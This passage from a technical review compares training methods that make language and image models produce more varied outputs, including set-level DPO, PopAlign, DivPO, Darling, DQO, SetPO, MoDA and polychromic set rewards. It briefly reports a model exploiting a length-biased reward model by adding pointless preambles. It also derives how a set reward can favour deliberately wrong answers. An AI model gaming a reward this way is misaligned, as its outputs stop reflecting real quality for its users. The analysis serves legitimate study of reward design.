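| Even split | 0.500 | 0.667 |

For a single occupation, a gender index of 0.110 corresponds to a split of about 94–6, an index of 0.318 to 80–20, and an index of 0.353 to 77–23. Fine-tuning on balanced pictures accounts for 86% of the total improvement in gender balance. Training on comparisons between sets then improved the balance slightly, while training on comparisons between single pictures made it somewhat worse. With only ten test occupations, differences of this size could easily depend on which ten were chosen.

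The fiction experiment used more than 8,000 story prompts. Llama 3-8B wrote the five preferred stories for each one, with instructions to make them fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. The older Llama 2-7B wrote the five rejected stories without genre instructions. After training Llama 3-8B on these sets, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each new story to a genre and score its quality on 14 yes-or-no questions. They used KL divergence to measure how far the stories were from an even mix of genres, so lower is better.

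| Method | Responses per set | Distance from even mix | Quality out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.170 | 10.57 |
| Multi-sample DPO | 3 | 0.126 | 10.67 |
| Multi-sample DPO | 5 | 0.142 | 11.48 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.125 | 10.62 |
| Multi-sample IPO | 3 | 0.094 | 11.19 |
| Multi-sample IPO | 5 | 0.050 | 10.81 |

All the multi-sample models did better than their single-response counterparts on both measures, though larger sets weren't always better than smaller ones. The differences in genre variety were modest. If the divergences use natural logarithms, DPO's stories were as varied as if they were spread evenly over 4.2 of the 5 genres, and the best model's were as varied as if spread over 4.8.

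It is hard to say how much of this comes from comparing sets. The single-response methods used one story from each set, so they trained on a third or a fifth as many stories per comparison. Ordinary DPO on all 25 cross pairs would be a fairer baseline. The preferred and rejected stories also came from different models, so the trained model learned the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 2 as well as the difference in genre. That could well explain some of the improvement in quality.

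### PopAlign's results

Li and colleagues trained SDXL for 750 iterations and tested it on 100 new prompts that didn't mention gender or race, generating 100 pictures for each. They measured discrepancy, the distance between the mix of people a classifier detects in the pictures and an ideal mix. HPS is an automatic image-quality score designed to predict human preferences, and CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

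| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| SDXL, supervised fine-tuning | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| SDXL, PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| SDXL already trained with DPO for quality | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| The same, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

If the ideal is an even split, the fall in gender discrepancy from 0.417 to 0.184 corresponds to a change from about 80–20 to 63–37. That is a large improvement, but the split is still uneven. If the measure pools all the prompts, it could also hide opposite stereotypes, since male engineers and female nurses would offset each other.

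Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred pictures reduced both discrepancies slightly less than half as much as PopAlign did, and it damaged image quality. Including the rejected pictures in training therefore helped a lot in this experiment. A small simulation by Li and colleagues suggests one reason. It used a distribution with a common cluster, a rare cluster and an unrelated third cluster that never appeared in the training data, just as trees and buildings never appear in pictures of doctors. Both methods evened out the common and rare clusters, but fine-tuning also erased the unrelated cluster, which PopAlign preserved.

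These comparisons don't show that sets were necessary, because the model with earlier DPO training had learned from general preferences about image quality, not from PopAlign's balanced data. A test of the set-level idea would train a model with ordinary DPO on the same preferred and rejected pictures, as Wang and colleagues did in their much smaller experiment.

A model trained to vary gender and race might ignore requests for a specific one, but this was a minor problem for PopAlign. When prompts named a gender or race, the classifier found it in 98.0% of PopAlign's pictures, compared with 99.8% for the original SDXL and 95.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also asked people to compare sets of five pictures, with three raters per comparison. The raters generally considered PopAlign's sets fairer than SDXL's and about equal in quality.

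The trade-off between image quality and bias depends partly on β. Li and colleagues tried values of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 and found that larger values gave better pictures but left more bias. They chose 5,000. These values aren't comparable with those used for text.

*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) reduces bias without comparing sets. It adjusts both the part of the model that reads the prompt and the part that draws the picture, and reports discrepancies of 0.032 for gender and 0.043 for race. These numbers can't be compared directly with PopAlign's because the tests differ, but they suggest that a developer with a fixed list of attributes now has good alternatives to comparing sets.

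### When averaging over responses helps with noisy labels

Comparing sets may also reduce labelling errors. Developers often save on labelling by assuming that a stronger model's response is better than a weaker model's. This is right on average but wrong for many individual pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing several responses from each model is more likely to give the right label, because lucky and unlucky responses average out.

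For example, if the stronger model's response is better in 60% of single pairs and the differences in quality are normally distributed, its average quality would be higher 67% of the time over three responses and 71% of the time over five.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 each wrote five responses per prompt, and the larger model's responses always counted as preferred. The researchers then compared models trained on these sets with models trained on single responses. Larger sets usually gave higher win rates, except for multi-sample IPO at five responses. When they repeated the procedure for several rounds with multi-sample DPO, using sets of five responses from earlier models, the win rate kept improving.

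They then replaced the assumed labels with GPT-4o's own verdicts on a fifth of the data, using sets of one, two and three.

| Labels | Sets of two or three compared with single responses |
|---|---|
| Larger model always preferred | Both did better |
| GPT-4o's verdict on each pair of sets | No real advantage, with a slight improvement for sets of two |

Models trained on GPT-4o's verdicts did much better than those trained on the assumed labels, but the difference shrank as the sets grew. Averaging therefore made up for some of the errors in the labels, but it didn't help once the labels were good. Wang and colleagues conclude that single comparisons work best when labels have no noise.

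GPT-4o also judged the trained models, and it could have favoured those trained on its own verdicts. The experiment measured general quality, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for variety when labels are clean. The additivity argument is a separate reason to expect that benefit to be limited.

In the Alpaca experiment, the label came from the name of the model, so larger sets took no rater time. Human raters would have to spend time judging the sets. They could use that time to make several ordinary comparisons instead, and errors in those would also average out during training.

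Several methods deal with noise more directly. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs of similar quality can harm DPO. Its method compares a whole group of images and weights each one by its standardised reward, so that near-ties count for little. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is right, reversed or really a tie, and adjusts training to match. It did better than the other methods at every level of noise in tests that swapped between 5% and 30% of the labels. A developer whose only problem is unreliable labels may therefore not need sets.

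### Who chose the preferred sets

Only the label-noise test in these experiments used preference labels from a judge comparing sets; GPT-4o compared them for quality. In the other experiments, a formula produced the uniform integers, prompts specified the genders, races and genres, and the Alpaca labels were based on model size. People judged some of the finished outputs from PopAlign, but those judgments weren't used in training.

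The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn from balanced examples when the developer already knows what balance looks like. They provide little evidence about training on raters' own judgements of sets, where the differences between sets would be smaller and raters would sometimes disagree. If one rater wanted more women and another cared about age, the loss would have to credit every picture in the winning set for both reasons.

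### Letting one response depend on another

The additivity limit comes from independent sampling, so having the model write the whole set as a single text can avoid it. The probability of a man followed by a woman is then π(man) × π(woman, given a man). Training can raise the chance of a woman after a man and of a man after a woman, while lowering the chance of repeats, so a mixed set can rank above both uniform ones.

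Li, Dai and Li used a version of this idea to generate training sentences for other models (*Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, 2025). The prompt contained the examples so far, and they used DPO to train the model to prefer a new, correct example over a copy, a near-copy or an incorrect one. When the model wrote examples one by one, DPO improved the classifier trained on them in 11 of 12 settings.

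Two of the same researchers and a new first author built on this approach in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), applying DPO to complete sets. The preferred text was a list of differently worded versions of the correct answer, and the rejected text was a list of near-identical ones. They wanted to catch false answers by checking whether a model contradicts itself when asked repeatedly. This method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. For Llama 3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.816 on a set of trivia questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. But for Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.708 to 0.698 on one of the three question sets.

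Training on lists may not add variety when users ask separately. A model could learn to put a man first and a woman second in every list. Each list would be balanced, but everyone who asked for one picture would still get a man. The 2026 study describes its test answers as nine independent sequences, which suggests that some of the variety carried over to separate answers. But the study measured error detection, not the range of viewpoints or people.

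Another way around the limit is to keep sampling outputs independently but compute the reward from the whole set during training. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses this approach. In 16 pictures of an underwriter, its trained model covered all ten combinations of race and gender, compared with five for the original model.

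## Rewarding each response for what it adds to its set

The easiest way to use a whole set during training is to still score each response individually but add a diversity bonus, which is extra reward for differing from the other responses in the set. The bonus for an answer shrinks as the model gives that answer more often, a correction that a fixed dataset of balanced sets doesn't provide.

These methods avoid the expense of having people judge the sets. A reward model or an answer checker scores quality, and a program measures how much the responses differ.

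### Unusual winners and typical losers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss and change only the pairs that go into it. When developers run DPO on a model's own outputs, they usually pair the response with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, chooses the pair differently:

1. Sample a pool of responses to one prompt and score each with a reward model.
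2. Separate out the responses near the top of the score range and those near the bottom.
3. Take the most unusual high scorer as the winner and the least unusual low scorer as the loser.
4. Train on the pair with ordinary DPO.

A setting called ρ determines how close a response's score must be to the highest or lowest score to be eligible to win or lose. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, responses scoring at least 0.17 can win and responses scoring at most 0.13 can lose. With ρ at 0%, the method is ordinary DPO. The researchers tried three definitions of "unusual": a low probability under the model, rare words compared with the rest of the pool, and a language model's judgment.

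In their first experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every correctly formatted persona had the same reward, so one with a rare name could be preferred over one with a common name. The table shows results from 10,000 outputs per model. The middle column is the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes. "Online" means the model wrote new pools throughout training.

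| Model | Different values | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO by word frequency, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online training made DPO's loss of variety worse, because as the model's outputs became less varied, so did the pools it learned from. Online training helped DivPO, probably because a name that becomes common can then be picked as the losing response. Quality, as scored by a separate reward model, held steady. The improvement over the original Llama is larger than it looks from the percentages, since fewer than half of Llama's outputs counted. The original Llama produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, compared with 5,400 for the online DivPO model.

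In the second experiment, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30% and unusualness based on probability, the DivPO model used 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model, and its reward was 6.4% lower. It scored higher than the original Llama on both diversity and reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" in 11 of 16 answers and 31 distinct words in total. The DivPO model used 58 distinct words, with the same average reward.

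The advantage was much smaller in full stories. When the original Llama wrote a paragraph from each list of words, the DivPO lists led to 15% more different words than the DPO lists, with 2% lower reward. Raising ρ to 50% increased the gain in different words to 30% and the drop in reward to 7%. The diversity figures are also only word counts, and picking low-probability responses may favour odd wording, so the results are stronger evidence of varied language than of varied stories.

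### Scoring every response

DivPO trains on only two responses from each pool, which had 100 in the keyword experiment. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains on every response it samples. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each gets a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average for the set, usually divided by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

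Darling, the method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changes the reward that goes into this calculation:

reward = quality × share of the other responses that differ from this one

A trained classifier decides which responses differ. In the earlier example of five answers about banning cars, with clusters of 3, 1 and 1, each of the three matching answers differs from two of the other four, so its diversity is 0.5. The other two answers each have a diversity of 1. If the matching answers have a quality of 0.8 and the other two 0.6, rewarding quality alone gives advantages of +0.08 and −0.12 respectively, before any division. Darling's rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the advantages become −0.08 and +0.12, and training favours the two minority answers.

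The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 user prompts with eight responses each. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of meaningfully different answers among ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
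| Llama 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, original | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Quality and variety both rose at both model sizes, but the diversity bonus doesn't account for all of the quality gain. Darling also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies small, noisy differences between responses of similar quality. At 8B, that change alone accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points gained over GRPO. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, it accounts for nearly all of the gain. GRPO won 61.1%, GRPO without the division won 68.1%, and Darling won 68.8%. On the same benchmark's hard prompts, Darling scored slightly lower than GRPO, at 31.1% against 33.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

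Variety required both adding the bonus and dropping the division. Dropping the division alone barely raised the number of different answers, and with the bonus alone the number reached only 3.35.

For competition mathematics, the researchers trained a second classifier on labels from Llama-3.3-70B and applied Darling to Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, single-answer accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with GRPO for the smaller model and 1.9 points higher for the larger one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively, probably because a model that keeps trying different approaches during training finds more solutions to learn from.

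### Removing a response to see what it added

Another way to score a response is to measure the set's diversity with and without it. The difference is the response's score. A near-copy of another response scores low because the set is about as diverse without it.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* does this with the determinant, in a method called DQO. For a set of k responses, training maximises

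sum of the k rewards + α × log det(L)

minus the usual KL penalty. L is the table of similarities between the responses, and α sets the weight of diversity. Near-copies push the determinant towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity, which would swamp the rewards. DQO therefore adds 1 to every entry on the table's diagonal. The credit for response i, before multiplying by α, is

log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

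where I is the identity matrix and L₋ᵢ is the table without response i. The denominator doesn't depend on response i, so including it reduces noise without changing the average update. With four responses, an answer identical to the other three gets a credit of 0.22, and one with no similarity to the others gets 0.69. One duplicate therefore no longer cancels the credit for the rest of the set.

A small experiment compared the determinant with mean pairwise distance as the diversity term. The researchers asked each trained model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers. With mean pairwise distance, two major cities dominated, because two clusters that are far apart can score well on that measure. The determinant gave the widest range of cities.

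On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, average reward was 5.92 with DQO, compared with 5.65 with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The best reward among ten responses rose from 8.39 to 8.74. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DQO's single-answer accuracy was 76.3%, close to GRPO's 76.8%, while its chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten was 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for GRPO. A rival method that rewards uncertainty in the choice of each word did slightly better than DQO on both GSM8K measures, but its average reward on Dolly was only 4.71.

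DQO's gain in quality depends on a moderate α. On Dolly, raising α from 1 to 2 made the responses more varied but cut the average reward to 5.42, below PPO's. Sets of two gave no clear gain in variety. Sets of eight gave more variety than sets of four but required twice as many responses.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures a response's contribution by removing it from the set, but uses a simpler score. It calculates each response's average similarity m to the others and scores the set by the average of −log(1 + m). A response's credit is the set's score minus the score without it, and SetPO adds λ times this credit to the response's advantage. The credit can be negative for a repeated answer, because removing it makes the set more varied on average.

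SetPO raised single-answer accuracy in mathematics at every model size the researchers tried. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K with six responses per problem and averaged the results over six benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips problems whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.4% | 47.2% |
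| GRPO with SetPO | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| DAPO | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| DAPO with SetPO | 46.7% | 53.8% |

SetPO's gains are smaller with DAPO than with GRPO, so a better training recipe can provide some of the same improvement. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was almost five points on two hard competition benchmarks.

A direct test of variety used Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. When trained using SetPO with seven responses per puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model found at least two different correct answers for 415 puzzles, up from 351. On those puzzles, the average number of different correct answers rose from 2.3 to 3.5.

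### Numbered roles and nearest neighbours

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which adds a short instruction to each prompt, such as "You are role 3". During training, the model answers each prompt in six roles. Each answer earns a diversity bonus of (1 − s)/2, where s is its similarity to the nearest of the other five answers. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ.

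The nearest neighbour matters because a response can be far from most of the set and still be a copy of one member. The table compares the bonuses for two arrangements of five answers, using the earlier similarities of 0.9 within a position and 0.2 between positions. "Repeated" answers share their position with at least one other answer. The values don't include the weights α and λ or Darling's multiplication by quality.

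| Method | Clusters of 3, 1, 1: repeated | Clusters of 3, 1, 1: unique | Clusters of 2, 2, 1: repeated | Clusters of 2, 2, 1: unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darling | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| DQO | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| SetPO | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| MoDA | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Darling, DQO and SetPO all penalize a pair of similar responses less than a group of three. MoDA gives both the same low bonus, so it strongly discourages even one repetition. This is useful for brainstorming, but less useful when a question has only two reasonable answers and six responses must include repeats. The methods also use different scales, so a weight that works for one is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

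For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, the results were as follows. Variety is the mean embedding distance between responses.

| Task | Variety, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out open-ended prompts | 0.132 → 0.482 | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Proposing hypotheses from data | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Proposing future papers | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

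Quality rose on NoveltyBench and fell somewhat on the two scientific tasks. With reasoning on, variety on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

On seven tests of general ability, the average rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without reasoning and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. The average rose from 46.7% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.9% to 60.7% for GLM-4-9B. Some of these jumps are suspiciously large. GLM's score on GSM8K went from 21.8% to 84.9% without any reward for correct answers, so it probably learned more about presenting answers properly than about maths.

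The tests of variety used the roles, while these tests of general ability did not. The paper presents this separation as an advantage, because a developer can get the model's standard behaviour by leaving out the role. But users who ask separately won't get the extra variety unless the developer assigns each of them a role. For the prompt "Name a shade of blue", 100 responses with roles contained 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model.

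*Forty Shades of Blue* also retrained the earlier methods on Qwen3-8B. DivPO raised general ability to 66.2%, while Darling left it at 62.7% with its original training prompts and lowered it to 57.9% with the new paper's prompts. This suggests that Darling's results depend on the training data and the tests, but it doesn't overturn them, because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than competing methods.

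### Adding the bonus or multiplying by it

DQO, SetPO and MoDA add diversity to the reward or the advantage, while Darling multiplies. The difference matters most when many answers are wrong.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and every answer also gets 0.5 times its diversity. Training reinforces a wrong answer if its total reward is above the set's average, which requires

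0.5 × (its diversity − average diversity) > share of correct answers

If 60% of the answers are correct, a wrong answer needs a diversity 1.2 above the average, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 10% are correct, it needs a diversity just 0.2 above the average, which an unusual mistake can easily have. The same weight can therefore be safe on easy problems and harmful on hard ones.

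SetPO adds its diversity credit, weighted by λ, after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. In a set where half the answers are correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −1, so a credit of 0.09 can't outweigh that unless λ is above 11. But if all the answers are wrong, every ordinary advantage is zero, and only the diversity credit guides training. This might help the model explore, but it can also teach it unusual mistakes. Combining SetPO with DAPO avoids the problem, because DAPO skips such sets.

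With multiplication, a wrong answer earns nothing however unusual it is. If the whole set is wrong, nothing changes. Multiplication has its own problems, though:

- **Negative scores.** Only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter, so a decent response can score −2. A diversity of 0.5 turns this into −1 and a diversity of 1 leaves it at −2, so the repeated answer gets the better reward. A developer has to shift the scores above zero first, and the size of the shift changes how much diversity counts.
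- **Problems with one good answer.** If seven of eight responses give the same correct answer and the other is wrong, each correct response has a Darling diversity of 1/7. The reward for being right is then only 0.14.
- **Mediocre but unusual responses.** A response with quality 0.5 and diversity 1 beats one with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.5.

Darling compared multiplying quality and diversity with adding them, using the 8B model on general instructions. For the additive version, it first put the two on the same scale. The results were close. Multiplication had a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and gave 5.49 different answers, compared with 53.2% and 5.23 for addition, which did slightly better on Arena-Hard. Darling chose multiplication mainly because it needs no weight. In MoDA's tests, a simple weighted sum was sensitive to the weight. A weight of 1 added little variety, while weights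 of 10 and 100 added a lot but damaged accuracy when the model used its roles.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, found a drawback even with a moderate diversity bonus. They trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to play characters, a task with no correct answers to check. A language model compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the method drops pairs if the two verdicts disagree. Winners earn a positive reward, which is smaller for longer responses, and losers earn a negative one. The method then adds a bonus for a response's distance from the average embedding of a small set.

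For the 3-billion-parameter model, removing parts of the reward had these effects. The two quality scores come from an existing role-play benchmark.

| Reward | Consistency with the character | Basic answer quality | Clusters of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdicts only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise verdicts and diversity | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Single-response scores and diversity | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

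The bonus widened the range of responses without reducing consistency, but basic answer quality fell. Cao and colleagues regard this as a real trade-off. When they replaced the pairwise verdicts with single-response scores, diversity dominated and the model drifted out of character. Even the full method produced fewer clusters than the untrained model's 3.28.

An additive bonus changes which outputs are best, whatever its weight. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that its bonus for varied images leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but in its derivation the total bonus for an image is a multiple of the final image's diversity. A varied image can therefore overtake one that scored higher under the original reward, which is presumably the bonus's purpose.

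### Where to set the quality gate

A quality gate gives the diversity bonus only to responses that are good enough. For maths or code, the gate can be correctness. A wrong answer then gets no bonus, but a correct one keeps its full reward even if it is common. This avoids reinforcing unusual mistakes, which addition can do, and reducing the reward for repeated correct answers, which multiplication does.

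Open-ended tasks need a threshold on the reward model's score. One number for all prompts works badly, because a typical score for a poem may be quite different from a typical score for a recipe. MoDA therefore scores five responses from the original model for each prompt and sets the threshold at

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. Responses below it get no bonus, but their reward still rises with their quality, so training still pushes them toward the threshold. The quality reward levels off well above the threshold, which keeps it from outweighing diversity.

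This formula is weak because it starts from the single lowest score. If the response that scored 2 had been broken and scored −5, the threshold would drop to −3.3, and almost anything would pass. A developer could avoid this by using the median or another percentile of the original scores, although five responses give only a rough estimate of either.

DivPO's ρ also adapts to each prompt, but it depends only on the range of scores in the current pool, so if all the responses are bad, the best of them can still be chosen. A threshold based on the original model at least gives a fixed point of comparison.

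A gate that is too low rewards nonsense for being unusual. In MoDA's tests, a reward for diversity alone produced the most varied responses, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. If the gate is too high, few responses are eligible for the bonus, and those are probably similar because the reward model scores them highly for the same reasons. The reward model's faults also affect the gate. MoDA's reward model favoured long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned to add pointless preambles. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the preambles recovered only part of the loss.

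Raters could help set the threshold by marking single responses, rather than sets, as acceptable or not. The developer would then choose the lowest threshold at which, say, 95% of the passing responses are acceptable. Reading 500 responses of 200 words takes one rater about seven hours, or five raters 33 hours in total, compared with about 670 hours for 1,000 comparisons between sets of long answers.

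Human judgment is harder to replace when deciding which differences count. None of these methods trains on human judgments of whole sets. Darling comes closest, because its classifier for general prompts relies on hand-labelled pairs from NoveltyBench. The others mostly use embeddings, word counts or the model's own probabilities. If an embedding gives more weight to tone than to the position an answer takes, the bonus will teach the model to vary its tone. A quality gate won't prevent this, because the answers may all be well written.

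## Reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole set

Diversity bonuses still reward each response separately, whereas set reinforcement learning gives one reward to a whole set and then works out how much credit each response should get. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in small simulated worlds in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, and Orney and colleagues later made it efficient enough for language models. The reward can be any score for a set that doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so in principle it could be a human rating.

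### From a set's score to each response's credit

The most direct approach is to sample many separate sets for a prompt, score each one, and make every response in the above-average sets more likely. This is expensive. It is also noisy, because a poor response in a good set gets the same credit as the response that made the set good. Orney and colleagues get many sets out of a few responses:

1. Sample N responses to a prompt.
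2. Form subsets of n responses, using either every possible subset or a random selection.
3. Score each subset.
4. Subtract the average score of all the subsets, which gives each subset's advantage.
5. Credit each response with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it.

The credit in step 5 is the marginal set advantage. It replaces the ordinary advantage in GRPO or a similar method, and the rest of the training code stays the same.

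Eight responses can form 70 different subsets of four, and each response belongs to 35 of them. These overlapping subsets provide less information than 70 freshly sampled sets, but they require sampling only 8 responses instead of 280.

The shortcut is unbiased, meaning that the average update over many draws points in the same direction as it would with fresh sets. The N responses are independent, so any n of them, chosen without regard to content, are as fair a sample as n new ones. Overlap makes the subsets' scores correlated, which adds noise but doesn't change their average. Step 4 subtracts an average that includes subsets containing the response in question. Orney and colleagues prove that this only multiplies the average update by a constant, which is N/n − 1 when the method uses every subset. The constant is 1 for subsets of four from eight responses, and 0 when N equals n, because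 there is only one subset and nothing to compare it with.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, arrive at almost the same credit. They take the average score of the subsets that contain a response and subtract the average score of those that don't. With all subsets of four from eight responses, this is exactly twice the marginal set advantage. They compared their method with the one from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which subtracts a smaller amount so that no response gets negative credit. Both methods have the same average update, so they train towards the same goal, but on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the 2026 method reduced a measure of noise in the updates by 77%. It also improved the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

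### The polychromic reward

Orney and colleagues apply this recipe to mathematics in a method called Poly-EPO. Its reward is a polychromic ("many-coloured") objective:

set score = average correctness × (number of distinct strategies / n)

A program checks the final answers. A language model reads all the responses to a prompt once and groups them into clusters by reasoning strategy. Computing the subset scores then takes only simple arithmetic. A response that is wrong because of a calculation error stays in the same cluster as correct responses that use the same method. Gibberish and unexplained guesses don't count as strategies.

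Suppose the model writes four responses. A and B are correct and use the same strategy, C is correct and uses a different one, and D is wrong and uses a third. The subsets of two score as follows.

| Subset | Average correctness | Share of distinct strategies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D, or B and D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

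The average over all six subsets is 0.667. The three subsets that contain A also average 0.667, so A's advantage is 0, and so is B's. C's subsets average 0.833, for an advantage of +0.167, and D's average 0.5, for −0.167. A reward for correctness alone would give A, B and C an advantage of +0.25 each. The set reward favours C, the correct response with the new strategy, and still discourages D, the wrong one.

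Now suppose that A, B and C are all correct and use the same strategy, D is wrong and uses a different one, and the subsets have three members. The subset without D is entirely correct but uses only one strategy, so it scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.333. Each of the three subsets with D scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444. The average across all four subsets is 0.417. D gets an advantage of +0.028 and each correct response gets −0.009, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct ones slightly less likely.

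### Exploration or a free ride

Orney and colleagues intend failed attempts to receive credit. In their example, a model tries dynamic programming, an efficient way to solve some coding problems, but its first attempts fail the tests. If training rewards only success, the model goes back to a slow but familiar exhaustive search. Credit for the failed attempts keeps the model trying the new strategy until it gets it right. An additive diversity bonus loses this effect as accuracy rises, but the polychromic reward can keep it.

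The same arithmetic also lets D free-ride. D solves nothing, and the subsets that include it score well only because their other members are correct. The formula does not test whether D's strategy could ever work.

The next table uses Poly-EPO's settings, with subsets of four from eight responses. Seven responses are correct and share a strategy. The columns give the eighth response's advantage under three rewards, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Pass@4 gives a subset a score of 1 if it contains at least one correct answer.

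| Eighth response | Correctness only | Pass@4 | Polychromic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, new strategy | 0 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Wrong, new strategy | −0.875 | 0 | +0.063 |
| Wrong, same strategy | −0.875 | 0 | −0.031 |

A wrong answer that uses a new strategy gets half as much credit as a correct one. If all eight responses are wrong, every subset scores zero and no response gets credit, as with Darling.

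In the long run, the reward can favour a model that is sometimes wrong over one that is always right. The following figures are deductions from the formula, not results that Orney and colleagues report. Suppose a model has one correct strategy, which it uses with probability s, and one wrong strategy. With sets of four, its expected score is s/2 − s⁴/4, which is highest when s³ = 1/2, or s is about 0.79. That model is wrong 21% of the time and scores 0.298, while a model that is always right scores 0.25. If the model could make every wrong answer count as a different strategy, its expected score would be highest with a third of its answers wrong.

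The incentive to mix in wrong answers depends on how many correct strategies the model has. With two equally common ones, the model still gains a little reward by doing so, but with three it doesn't. The incentive is therefore strongest on problems with only one correct strategy. Training may also stop well before the model reaches the mix that maximizes reward, although Poly-EPO used no KL penalty to limit how far the model could move.

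A developer who doesn't want to reward wrong answers could count only the strategies that led to at least one correct answer in the subset, and divide by n as before. In the first example, this gives the same advantages as the polychromic reward. In the second, every subset scores 1/3, so D gains nothing. However, this reward doesn't encourage a promising strategy until it produces its first correct answer.

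### What pass@k training encourages

The best-known set reward is pass@n, of which pass@4 is one case. Let p be the chance that one response is correct. All n responses are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the average set scores 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A set that already contains a correct answer always scores 1, so the advantage of a correct answer is

1 − [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] = (1 − p)ⁿ

A set that contains a wrong answer succeeds only if one of the other n − 1 responses is correct, so the advantage of a wrong answer is

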